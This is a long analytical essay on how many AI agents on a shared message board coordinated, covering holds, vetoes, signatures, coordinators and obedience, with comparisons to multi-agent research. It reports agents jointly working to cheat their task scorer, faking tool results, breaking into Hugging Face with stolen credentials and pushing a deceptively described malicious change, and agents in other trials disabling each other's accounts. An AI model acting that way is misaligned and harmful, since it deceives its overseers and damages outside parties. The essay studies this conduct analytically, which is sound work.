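Most of the July agents were copies of the same model, which might have made them more willing to cooperate. A well-known argument for this, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality in the 1980s, is that two players who think the same way and face the same choice can each expect the other to choose as it does. Each should then compare the outcome if both help with the outcome if both refuse, and the first is better.

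Biologists also study cooperation among copies, because an animal's cells are clones. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* notes that reciprocity can evolve between unrelated individuals, but that the cells of early animals probably did not rely on it. However, copies of a model need not share a fate as an animal's cells do. Each July agent, for example, had its own task to pass or fail.

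Being copies was not enough to make agents cooperate in the public goods game. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, yet the o1-mini agents free-rode on each other 69% of the time. But the game did not identify the other players as copies, and the argument for cooperating with copies only works if a player knows, or at least suspects, that the others think as it does.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested what happens when a model is told that it is playing itself. Two models played 20 rounds, and each received 10 points per round. Their contributions were again multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly between them. If both gave everything, each got 16 points, and if both gave nothing, each kept 10. If one gave everything and the other gave nothing, the first got 8 points and the second got 18. GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played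 Qwen3. In half of the games, the instructions said only that the opponent was another AI agent. In the other half, they falsely gave the player's own model name as the opponent's.

The effect depended on what else the instructions said. When both players had been told to put collective welfare first, the player's own name lowered contributions in all four models, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points out of 10. When both had been told to maximise their own points, it raised them by between 2.0 and 3.3. With neutral instructions, the difference was about half a point at most. (At one point the paper's text says that the selfish pairs also gave less, but its table of results shows them giving more, which agrees with its description of the other games with selfish players.)

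Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking for the players' reasoning. Most of the effect disappeared. The largest change in any pairing was 1.3 points, and among the selfish pairs two models gave slightly more and two slightly less. The repeated reminders may have distorted the first set of games. In one of those games, Claude Sonnet 4 counted its seventh reminder and took the repetition as increasing emphasis on competition.

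A model's belief that it is facing itself can increase or decrease cooperation, and the wording of the instructions can have a larger effect. It is also unclear what the July agents believed. They wrote of "exact duplicates", but they meant agents with the same task, not agents running on the same model. Similarity may still have made help easier to give by letting agents understand each other's very short messages.

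### Training to collaborate

OpenAI had trained the internal model for collaboration, and the agents behaved as one would expect if that training had worked. Some reasoned that they should join a team as soon as they discovered one, before working out what it could do for them. Such a learned habit would lead agents to help even when neither reciprocity nor self-interest gave them a reason to.

Agents don't necessarily need special training to avoid free-riding. The four non-reasoning models in the public goods game always gave more than 5 tokens, although the prompts didn't give them a goal or tell them how to behave. Only a comparison with a similar model that lacked collaboration training could show whether that training made the July agents more generous. Some agents on the board ran on GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but Wijk and colleagues don't report how freely each model helped.

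### A problem in common

In a public goods game, the players want the same points, and each can keep what it doesn't give. The July agents mostly wanted a way past the same scorer, and an agent that found one could share it and still use it. An agent that contributed to the search could therefore get the full benefit itself, whereas a player in the seven-agent game gets back less than a quarter of each token it contributes.

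This explanation is incomplete, because agents made time for each other's separate problems from the beginning. In the early hours of the board, most messages were about finding valid solutions to particular tasks. The projects against the scorer became the main topic only later.

An agent called 9180 asked another, LIBRAW42535, for an attack it thought LIBRAW42535 had developed. LIBRAW42535 said it was working on a different flaw in different software. It had nothing to hand over, but it offered to review 9180's attack if 9180 sent the details. Other agents built tools or attacks for tasks that weren't theirs. One admitted that this wouldn't directly help its own task, but thought it might free other agents to find something generally useful.

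That last thought is close to self-interest, though indirectly. The offer to LIBRAW42535's questioner is harder to explain that way. The common problem probably explains the projects' size and subject, but the agents were willing to help before the projects began.

### What sharing can use up

A message remains available no matter how many agents read it. If this is an important reason for the agents' generosity, they should find it harder to cooperate over resources that run out.

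Experiments on shared resources suggest that cooperation can be hard for language models. In GovSim (2024), agents drew on a common resource and discussed how much to take, and smaller models often exhausted it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a donor game, in which players decide how much to give to others, and found that norms could develop over successive generations of agents.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, made the problem harder by not telling agents how their catch would affect the future. Their agents fish in a lake whose stock grows back each round by an amount that depends on how many fish are left. If a lake can hold 100 fish and has 50, it regains 5 at the study's low growth rate and 15 at its high one. When the agents catch more than the lake regains, the stock shrinks, and below 50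 fish, a smaller stock regains fewer fish each round. Each agent has to eat a fixed amount per round. A run ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

After fishing, agents could give up some of their own resources to punish one another. They also saw how some of the others had done, then each proposed a rule for the group and voted on the proposals. Some agents began with an altruistic attitude, such as wanting to preserve the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one.

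Altruism did not always help. At the low growth rate, groups of the larger models lasted longer when they started out altruistic, but groups of the smaller models collapsed early either way. At the high growth rate, the smaller models often did better when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lasted longest at the high rate and often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 levelled off at around 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's result is more evidence against a simple link between reasoning and selfishness.

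Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With neither the vote nor information about how others had done, groups survived for 16.2 rounds on average. They survived for 17.6 rounds with only the information and 27.1 with only the vote. Seeing who did well can encourage agents to copy whoever is overfishing, while a vote gives them a common limit. The benefit of voting varied between models. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups using the other models lasted 32.3.

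Some of the resources the July agents shared could run out. Their predecessors had overloaded the software repository once, and access to Hugging Face could also disappear if too many agents used it. One agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had read the records it wanted, because if many other agents used the method, someone might fix the flaw it relied on.

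## Holds, ownership and vetoes

Agents can also spoil a shared resource without using it up, by changing it at the same time. Suppose a file lists three tools, and two agents each want to add a different one. Both read the file. The first agent adds its tool and saves, then the second adds its tool to the copy it read earlier and saves that. The second save overwrites the first, a problem programmers call a lost update. The file now lists four tools instead of five, and neither agent has seen an error message.

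Language models are especially prone to lost updates because they are slow. An ordinary program might take a hundredth of a second between reading a file and saving it, while an agent may reason for minutes. If other agents change the file about once an hour, at random times, the program has about a 1 in 360,000 chance of overwriting one of their changes, while an agent that takes five minutes has about an 8% chance.

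Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop".

### Locks and leases

Engineers usually prevent conflicting changes with a lock, a marker that gives one party sole use of something until that party removes it. An agent has to check that the lock is free and take it in a single step, or two agents could see that it's free and both take it. Some systems enforce a lock by refusing changes from anyone who doesn't hold it. Others rely on everyone to check first, so an agent that forgets can still change the file.

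If an agent crashes while it holds a lock, the lock may stay in place forever. A lease is a lock that expires after a set time unless its holder renews it. With a ten-minute lease, a crashed agent blocks the others for at most ten minutes.

But a silent agent may only be slow. If it reasons for twelve minutes without renewing its ten-minute lease, another agent may have taken over by the time the first one saves its work, causing another lost update. A well-designed system therefore also rejects changes from any agent whose lease has run out.

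### Claiming work with lock files

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a large project at Anthropic that used a simple lock. Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, each working on its own copy of the project and sending finished changes to a shared copy.

An agent claimed a job by adding a text file to a folder called "current_tasks". This lock file was named after the job, for example "parse_if_statement.txt". If two agents claimed the same job, the software that managed the shared copy forced the second one to pick another. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, sent its work to the shared copy and removed its lock file.

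A course at UT Austin teaches that agents can claim jobs by any single-step method, as long as their files are also kept apart. The claim prevents two agents from doing the same job, and the separate copies prevent them from overwriting each other's unfinished work. Carlini found that agents' changes still clashed often when they merged them, but that the agents could usually resolve the conflicts. He gave them no coordinator and no other means of communication. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

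The locks helped little when the agents first tried to compile the kernel, and 16 agents did no better than one. Until then, the project had offered many separate jobs, such as fixing failing tests, and each agent could take a different one. Compiling the kernel was one enormous job, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

A lock can keep two agents off the same job, but it can't divide a job between them. Carlini had to do that himself, by changing the tests so that an established compiler handled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. Different agents then found different bugs in different files.

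Carlini doesn't mention any expiry for the lock files. He once saw an agent accidentally shut down the program running it. If an agent did this mid-job, its lock file would presumably remain until somebody removed it. With plenty of other jobs available, one abandoned claim would do little harm.

### When agents mishandle locks

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, had a much worse experience with locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents of equal status that coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same task.

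Agents held the lock on a shared file for too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, some tried to take it when they already had it, and some changed the file without taking it. Twenty agents spent most of their time waiting, so they got about as much done as two or three would have.

Leases would have freed locks held by agents that crashed or forgot to release them, but only enforcement can stop agents from writing without a lock. Leases also wouldn't have ended the waiting, since Lin reports that the lock was a bottleneck even when it worked correctly. The compiler project probably avoided this bottleneck because each claim there covered a single job, whereas Cursor's agents all needed to update the same file.

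Agents hold locks too long, perhaps partly because they have a poor sense of time. Carlini found that Claude can't tell how much time is passing and will spend hours running tests if nobody intervenes. An agent can check a clock, but it has to think to do so.

Cursor then dropped the locks and let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. In the tool list example, the second agent's save would fail, and that agent would have to read the new list before trying again. Lin found this simpler and more reliable. However, the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, which he attributes to the lack of hierarchy. Cursor eventually had some agents plan and others carry out the plans.

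### Keeping to one's own files

Agents can also avoid collisions if each edits only its own files. In Anthropic's main game-building experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked on a shared codebase for 12 hours. Anthropic measured how many of the agents' proposed changes reached the main version, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the main version. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because they rarely edited each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, so we can't tell from this experiment whether sharing files leads to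 better work than dividing them up.

Agents can't divide up the work when their tasks require incompatible changes to the same file. Anthropic tested this by assigning three copies of a model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about each other. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code as someone else's.

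Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them an agent first locked the others out and then let them back in. In many successful runs, agents apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to decide.

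The July agents had an easier problem because their aims were mostly compatible. An agent that respected another's claim was usually protecting work that might also help with its own aims.

### Rules that nothing enforced

A hold on the July board was a request to leave something alone for now. It was weaker than a lock because nothing stopped an agent from ignoring it. Two agents could also post holds on the same file under different message names without either getting an error. But a hold probably stayed on the board for anyone who looked, since Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent successfully deleting or editing a message, although some tried.

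Agents also used "owner" for the agent responsible for a file or project, "GO" for permission to proceed, and "STOP" or "VETO" for an objection. They wrote and reasoned as though they belonged to an organisation with teams, deadlines and project phases.

One agent noted that the owner of a resource had not posted an update and that many others were violating the hold. It decided it could still abide by the hold, and went to look up a team's deadline. This is more obedient than Lewis's account of conventions or Bicchieri's account of norms would predict, since in both, people conform because they expect enough others to do so. The agent may have been treating the hold more like an instruction than a convention or norm.

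Wijk and colleagues judge that the rules worked better in some cases than in others and that agents often seemed to follow them sensibly, but they don't give a compliance rate. They had an AI system search the transcripts for team structures and coordination, but had little time to read what it found. They also worry that their AI assistants made the agents look more coordinated than they were. Individual cases can show that a hold or veto sometimes changed what an agent did, but they can't show how often this happened.

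### An owner that fell silent

In the most detailed case, a team had built an easier version of one of the programs they were supposed to attack. They placed it in a shared store, hoping the system would load it if the original was ever reset. Only one agent, B, was supposed to write to that location. Then the file disappeared, and B did not respond.

Another team member, D, had its own copy of the file. It considered contacting two other members, A and E, and thought the team needed a threshold for deciding when to act. While it waited, it checked that its copy worked. It also weighed the rule against the loss, asking, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?"

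D then looked for a precedent. In an earlier emergency, an agent called C had waited a certain time before uploading an approved file. D decided to do the same and to announce a countdown first. Nobody posted a veto, and D uploaded its copy. When B eventually returned, it thanked D for taking over. It added "I_HOLD_writes_monitorTarget", which seems to mean that B would hold off writing and watch the target instead.

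D's countdown did much the same job as a lease, since it let the team carry on when an owner had stopped responding. But there are important differences:

| | Lease | D's countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the time limit | Whoever designs the system, in advance | The agent that wants to take over |
| When the clock starts | When the holder takes or renews the lease | When the other agent announces its plan |
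| Who can prevent the takeover | The holder, by renewing | Anyone who posts a veto in time |
| What stops the old holder from writing later | The system, if it checks for expired leases | Only the old holder's restraint |

The countdown was in some ways more flexible than a lease, which would have expired after B had been silent for long enough, whether or not anything was wrong. D acted because the file was missing, and other members of the team could have objected if they knew something D didn't.

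It was also riskier. Two agents could have announced countdowns at the same time, and both would have uploaded a file when nobody objected. If B had been in the middle of preparing a new version when D took over, B could have returned and overwritten D's copy. And since the agent that wants to act also chooses how long to wait, it can choose a time that suits itself. D limited its own choice by following what C had done. (The published account leaves out how long C waited, so it is unclear whether that was long enough for others to object.)

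B's thanks suggest that it accepted an emergency exception to the one-writer rule, and D's reasoning shows that it took the rule seriously before breaking it. This is good evidence that the two agents shared an expectation about who should write, but it doesn't show that agents on other teams had the same rule.

### Ignored holds and short deadlines

In another case, an agent found that somebody had overwritten its code repository even though it had posted a hold. A job it had scheduled from the repository would now run the wrong code. The agent blamed "someone reckless or malign" and decided to restore its own version as quickly as possible and post a veto.

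The board was so crowded that the other agent may not have seen the hold. A system like Cursor's, which rejected changes based on an old version, could at least have forced the other agent to look again before saving. Restoring the file was also risky, because if the other agent had needed its own version, it could have changed the file back, and the two might have gone on overwriting each other.

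Another agent posted a fairly high-stakes plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited only about 40 seconds, noted in its reasoning that no veto had come, and proceeded.

Silence after 40 seconds means little. Suppose, for example, that five agents might object to a plan, and each checks the board once every ten minutes, independently of the others. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often the July agents checked.

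Each agent has a 40 in 600 chance of looking during the 40 seconds, or about 6.7%, and so a 93.3% chance of not looking. The chance that none of the five looks is 0.933 to the fifth power, or about 71%, which leaves only about a 29% chance that at least one sees the plan in time. With a five-minute window, each agent has an even chance of looking, and the chance that at least one does rises to about 97%.

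An agent that sees the plan also needs time to think and post its objection. The last column assumes that this takes 30 seconds:

| Time allowed for a veto | Chance that at least one of five agents looks | Chance that at least one looks early enough to reply |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 29% | 8% |
| 1 minute | 41% | 23% |
| 2 minutes | 67% | 56% |
| 5 minutes | 97% | 95% |

The slower the objectors are, the more a short window favours the proposer. With a 40-second window, there would probably be no objections even if all five agents opposed the plan.

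Even the figure for five minutes may be too optimistic. It assumes that agents look at the board independently, but hundreds of agents could be busy with the same project at once. It also assumes that any agent that looks will object if there is a problem. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model tend to make the same decisions, including the same bad ones. If the proposer has overlooked a danger, five copies of the proposer may well overlook it too.

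Requiring a minimum wait or at least one agent's approval would easily fix the timing. Approval shows that somebody has read the proposal, which the absence of a veto does not. The drawback is delay, which matters when the proposing agent is about to run out of budget.

### The email that an agent did not send

A request for consent worked much better when an agent asked whether it could email a stranger. The agent wanted access to a private dataset and considered sending the dataset's owner a polite message about its research. It had found email login details on a computer that the agents had broken into.

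The agent hesitated because this might count as social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). So it described what it had found on the board and asked for "team_CONSENT_or_VETO".

Another agent read the request, considered whether the email would go against the task, and concluded that it was probably unwanted contact or social engineering. It posted a veto and advised the first agent to get data only through Hugging Face directly. The first agent wrote in its reasoning, "Clear VETO, do not email", and appears to have complied.

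The veto came from 38148C, apparently the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials. 38148C objected to emailing a person but left the agents free to keep seeking the data by other means.

The first agent already had doubts before it asked, so it might have dropped the idea without a veto. Still, in its reasoning it cited the veto, and named the agent that posted it, as grounds for not sending the email. This case is therefore stronger evidence that a veto could influence an agent than the cases where nobody objected and the agents did what they had already planned.

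### When no hold meant permission

One agent obtained credentials for a cloud computing service and checked the board before using them. It found no holds and noted that nothing on the board prohibited using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

Agents can check for holds to find out whether their actions would interfere with another agent's work. If two agents are using the same server, it makes sense for one to check for holds before restarting it. But the absence of a hold doesn't show whether the server's real owner has given permission, and no agent on the board could give permission on the owner's behalf. The agent had checked for a conflict with its peers and then took the absence of a hold as the owner's permission.

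The same confusion affected one of the AI assistants in the outside investigation. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The assistant suggested that a first analysis might have overstated how concerning this was, partly because the board had approved it. That approval came only from other agents taking part in the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues call the behaviour straightforwardly malicious and deceptive.

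### Why agents began to sign messages

A veto or a GO is also of little use if anyone can post it under somebody else's name, and nothing on the board prevented this. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, one agent admitted that it had confused two names, accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action that nobody had wanted.

Another agent worried that a message might be a deliberate fake, since anyone could post under any name. CDA23, the agent coordinating much of the activity that day, then announced that because of the impersonation, future GO messages would need a signature.

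A digital signature relies on two linked keys, which are long strings of characters. An agent keeps one key secret and publishes the other. It uses the secret key and the text of its message to calculate a signature, which it adds to the end of the message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches both the key and the exact wording. An agent that uses another agent's name but doesn't have its secret key can't produce a valid signature. The check also fails if someone changes HOLD to GO in a signed message.

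A signature on the board showed that a message came from whoever had posted the matching public key, but not that this agent was entitled to the name it used. If an impostor had been the first to post a key under the name CDA23, its signatures would have passed every check. Companies and websites often have a trusted third party confirm who owns a key, but the agents had no such party. A valid signature also didn't show whether the sender had any right to give an order, so agents still had to decide that.

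Some agents did use the system carefully. One checked the signatures on the first signed message, a later question, and a later plan that asked some agents to hold. It then announced that the signatures were valid and that it would hold. Another agent made its own key pair and decided to sign only high-stakes messages, such as permission to proceed and confirmations.

Nineteen identities had posted public keys by the end of 13 July, and together they had signed 429 messages. CDA23 signed 90, the most of any agent, while three agents signed one each. The first key appeared at 07:33 and the nineteenth at 09:50, so the practice spread in a little over two hours. Mailboxes, by comparison, took about 13 hours from the first attempt to the first clear case of copying.

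Signing may have spread faster because CDA23 required it for GO messages, whereas mailboxes were only a convenience. The agents had also just seen what could go wrong without it. The later agents that rediscovered the board also adopted signing and posted many more signed messages.

But a signature offers no protection if nobody checks it. One agent saw a message that appeared to be signed by an agent called FreshX and considered whether to verify the signature. It seems to have gone ahead without doing so, and later reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. Anyone could have typed FreshX's name and added a random string of the right length. An unchecked signature can be more dangerous than none, because it may persuade an agent to follow an order it would otherwise have questioned.

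## Coordinators and deference to rank

Any agent on the July board could ask another to do a job, and OpenAI had not put any of them in charge. Even so, a few agents soon began assigning work to many others, which often accepted it, reported back and passed parts of it on.

### How PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator

The best-documented coordinator is PHASEONE[big]. It joined on 9 July with the same task as the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, and received the founder's notes. This handover was the closest thing to an appointment, but PHASEONE10841 could not pass on authority over the other agents because it had none.

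PHASEONE[big] learned from the notes what others had already tried. Its large budget also suited it to the role, because an agent that gives out work must still be running when the results come in. Ability probably mattered less, since most agents on the board were copies of one model and a coordinator was unlikely to be cleverer than the agents it directed.

PHASEONE[big] noticed "too many duplicate efforts" and decided to delegate. At about 09:40, it told another agent, CAP8727NEW, which parts of a problem it was already working on and suggested others for CAP8727NEW to take. Forty minutes later, it asked a third agent to take a separate area and stay out of the first two. By about 13:00, it had given out 31 assignments, nine of them for the project on falsifying tool results.

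It eventually sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share of all assignments peaked at about 20% on 9 July, fell to about 5% by 11 July, and was about 10% over the periods when it was active. These figures are rough because they compare counts from two different ways of identifying an assignment. Its share fell because it became less active and because other coordinators became busier once the attack on Hugging Face began.

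Most of the assignments PHASEONE[big] gave other agents were about making a cheat look legitimate to the scorer, which would have helped everyone. A few early ones asked for honest ways to attack its own target. That comes close to free-riding, although the agents it asked may have had the same task.

A coordinator had probably appeared at least once before PHASEONE[big] existed. In a transcript from 26 June, an agent on an earlier board appears to discuss instructions from another agent and to describe that agent as coordinating. OpenAI later erased that board, so the July agents had no messages from that group to copy.

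### Roles and delegation

The agents used some titles themselves, such as "owner" and "lane". The investigators also describe agents as coordinators and recruiters:

| Role | What the agent did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Gave work to many agents | PHASEONE[big], JAN183411, LILY |
| Owner | Took charge of one project or resource | US58, for research into unexplained resets |
| Recruiter | Looked for agents willing to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks | 33340B, OUR50414 |
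| Worker in a lane | Did one part of a larger project | Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face |

An agent could have several roles. PHASEONE[big] did some of the technical work itself, and the recruiters in the table also owned the project they recruited for.

Agents that took on PHASEONE[big]'s assignments often gave parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found nine agents that had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17 to 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents. The nine agents may not all have carried out their assignments.

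One project shows what a coordinator could add. An agent called 49903 had thought of a way to learn about the scorer: before submitting its answer, an agent would leave behind a script that reported to the board when the scorer started. Several agents with little budget left tried this on the morning of 9 July and proved that it could work, but interest then faded. PHASEONE[big] read their reports, made the project a priority and assigned a series of owners to find volunteers for more experiments. Attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early on 11 July, the owners recruited an agent called URI23816B, and several others helped it prepare its script. After URI23816B submitted its answer, the script sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

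Assigning a problem to one agent didn't always help. Some agents' environments were crashing and returning to an earlier state, and PHASEONE[big] put US58 in charge of finding out why. US58 tried many approaches and made little progress. Then two large waves of resets around midnight on 11 July caught the agents off guard, and several began building systems to monitor for resets. The agent NEWSIG built the one that worked, and Wijk and colleagues don't mention anyone assigning it the job.

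An agent could also direct others without giving orders, by posting something they could use. The investigators had an AI system score each message by how much it changed what its readers did. The highest-scoring post on the board was a package of code for the project to replace the target programs.

### New coordinators during the attack

Other coordinators emerged during the attack on Hugging Face. Agent 38148c, which found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, wrote in its reasoning that it had to report to "MARB". This was probably MARB051, which may have assigned it the search. The next morning, after another agent confirmed 38148c's method of getting private files, MARB051 left another project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.

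JAN183411 became an important coordinator after it was the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. It had just shown that it knew how to get in, so it was an obvious agent to ask what to do next. JAN183411 and several others, including LILY, then assigned agents to lanes.

PHASEONE[big] had a smaller part in the attack. It assigned agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ones that supplied the agents' target programs, because a connection would have let the agents swap in easier versions. They found none. PHASEONE[big] then seemed to stop pursuing the idea, and its transcript ends shortly afterwards.

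Rank on the board seems to have depended on the project. Agents with recent, useful discoveries led the largest operation, and the agent that had directed much of the earlier work did not automatically take charge.

### After the coordinators stopped

Activity on the board fell sharply after the attack's eleven main coordinators stopped. Many of the agents they had been leading stopped at the same time, so the drop doesn't show that the group couldn't function without its leaders.

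Suppose that 500 agents each send ten messages an hour, and that 400 of them, including every coordinator, stop at once. The group's total falls by 80%, from 5,000 messages an hour to 1,000, although each remaining agent is as busy as before. Wijk and colleagues don't report whether each remaining agent did less work, or did it less well, than before, which they would need to show to establish that the group depended on its coordinators.

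According to the investigators, another cause of the decline was that the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.

Some agents continued to organise and to follow a coordinator after the best-known coordinators had gone, which is some evidence that the group could manage without those eleven. On 13 July, CDA23, whose signing rule other agents adopted, was coordinating a renewed effort to break into the software repository that hosted the board. Agents obtained administrator credentials for the repository that day. CDA23 may have been coordinating already, so this doesn't show that it had replaced anyone.

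### Why agents accepted assignments

An agent might accept an assignment for at least three reasons. It might obey because the sender has authority over it. It might think the job is worth doing and find it convenient for somebody to decide who does what. Or it might treat a message as an instruction because it is worded like one, without giving much weight to who sent it.

These reasons lead to different behaviour when an assignment is bad or comes from a stranger. An agent that obeys authority should follow a coordinator even when it doubts the plan, but should ignore the same request from an unknown agent. An agent that cares about dividing up the work should accept a good assignment from anyone and drop a pointless one. An agent that treats any request as an instruction should follow every assignment, good or bad, whoever sends it.

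The best figures come from the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, about 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July, and record every reason each agent gave. It found that 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour.

So at most a quarter gave an order as a reason for joining. The number may be lower, since the label covers both agents that were told to join and agents that simply took a vacant part of the work. Because 97 of the 100 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, at least 22 of the 25 must have had that reason too.

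The investigators did not have time to check the labels behind these figures in detail, and an agent may follow an order without mentioning it. The figures also cover an hour that came several hours before JAN183411 got into Hugging Face's machines, so they are weak evidence of how agents behaved once the attack had its main coordinators.

Other transcripts suggest that agents didn't need orders. One agent discovered the board, marvelled at the size of the group and considered joining the "reset orchestration lane" of its own accord. PHASEONE[big]'s early messages were more like proposals than commands. It wrote "SUGGEST_YOU_TAKE" to one agent and "PLEASE_TAKE" to another, and explained who was already doing what.

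An agent called KAM1196A used the clearest language of obedience. When asked to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, it reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "We should obey collective." But it later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. And because it wrote of obeying the collective, not the coordinator, it may have been thinking more of a duty to the group than of rank.

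### Experiments on obedience

Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment is the classic test of obedience in people. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how 40 men came to Yale University to act as a "teacher", believing they were helping with somebody else's experiment. Each sat at a panel of 30 switches labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The experimenter told him to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks. If he hesitated, the experimenter used set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

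The learner was an actor. After the twentieth shock, at 300 volts, he banged on the wall and refused to take part. Many of the men went on to the last switch anyway, although the experimenter had no power to make them. Robbins, however, argues in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that the audio tapes of the sessions don't support the usual story about obedience.

Researchers have repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with language models, both as stand-ins for people and as subjects themselves. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) used models to imitate Milgram's volunteers. Fewer of the simulated people obeyed as the shocks increased, with a jump in refusals at 300 volts. Since the models' training data probably included accounts of Milgram's work, the researchers also wrote a scenario with a different story.

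Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested how language models respond to pressure. They ran 11 open-source models through eight versions of the experiment, 30 times each, for 2,640 trials. Most models reached the final shock level or came close before refusing, and they continued to comply while expressing distress.

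This shows that a model can go along with an authority figure against its own stated objections. But Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that part of the cause may simply be repetition. A model that has written the same kind of response many times tends to continue the pattern and may have trouble stopping. An agent on the board that had accepted a string of small assignments might accept the next one for the same reason, whether or not it recognised any rank.

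Authority can also affect how a model responds to a single request. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that appeals to authority made a model more likely to comply with requests its developer had designed it to refuse, as did appeals to an earlier commitment and to a shared identity. A coordinator's message could contain all three, which makes it hard to say which one worked.

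There is a more basic problem with applying these experiments to the July agents. Milgram's volunteers had to choose between obeying the experimenter and sparing the learner, a choice that can separate obedience from kindness. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) prompted models to adopt different personalities and put them through Milgram's experiment. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were more likely to disobey when prompted to be highly agreeable, and the agreeable versions often expressed concern for the learner and apologised for the shocks.

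Agents on the board rarely had to choose between obeying a coordinator and being kind to other agents, because coordinators asked for work that was supposed to help those agents. The people who stood to be harmed, at Hugging Face and elsewhere, were not on the board, so they could not object there.

The search for a link between Hugging Face and the target programs comes closest to a test of deference. PHASEONE[big] said in the assignment that the two systems were probably separate, but agents carried out the search anyway. That could be deference, or it could be good judgement, because a link would have been valuable enough to justify a search that would probably fail.

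### Flat and layered teams

Following a coordinator can make sense even if the coordinator has no authority or special ability. Suppose 30 agents each pick one of 30 useful jobs at random, without consulting each other. The chance that nobody picks a particular job is (29/30)³⁰, or about 36%. On average, the agents cover about 19 jobs and leave 11 undone. If one agent hands out the jobs from a list, the group covers all 30.

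Copies of one model may do worse than if they chose jobs at random, because they tend to prefer the same job, as Anthropic's game-building trial suggested. A coordinator solves this by giving identical agents different instructions, as long as they use its list rather than another agent's.

The July board never had a single list. Most assignments came from agents other than PHASEONE[big], so coordinators could still duplicate each other's work. On 11 July, for example, two agents developed similar ways of faking their tool results at about the same time, in a project that PHASEONE[big] had helped to start.

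A division of labour can also make one agent responsible for the difficult jobs. Cursor's agents of equal status kept to small, safe changes. Lin found that none of them took a whole feature from start to finish, and the project went for long periods without progress.

Cursor replaced this arrangement with three roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Workers each took a task and worked on it until it was done, without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of workers could then change the same project with few conflicts, and in close to a week they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

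Cursor had also created another layer, an integrator that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but removed it because it held up the work and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Lin concludes that agents need enough structure to keep them from duplicating work and drifting, but that too much makes the system fragile.

Cursor's account is evidence that layers can help, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because Cursor introduced fresh starts along with the new roles. Lin also writes that the wording of the prompts mattered more than the choice of model or the software around it. In *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents*, a critic called embedding-shape objects that the company implied success without enough evidence. Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later system in which one root planner delegates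 to other planners and to workers. It reports that dividing the roles improved coordination but revealed new problems with synchronizing the agents' work.

Carlini's compiler project shows that a team can work without a coordinator while there are separate tasks to claim, but he had to divide up the work on the Linux kernel himself. The July agents also needed somebody to divide up their work, because many of them were working on one large problem, how to get past the scorer, which wasn't already split into separate tasks.

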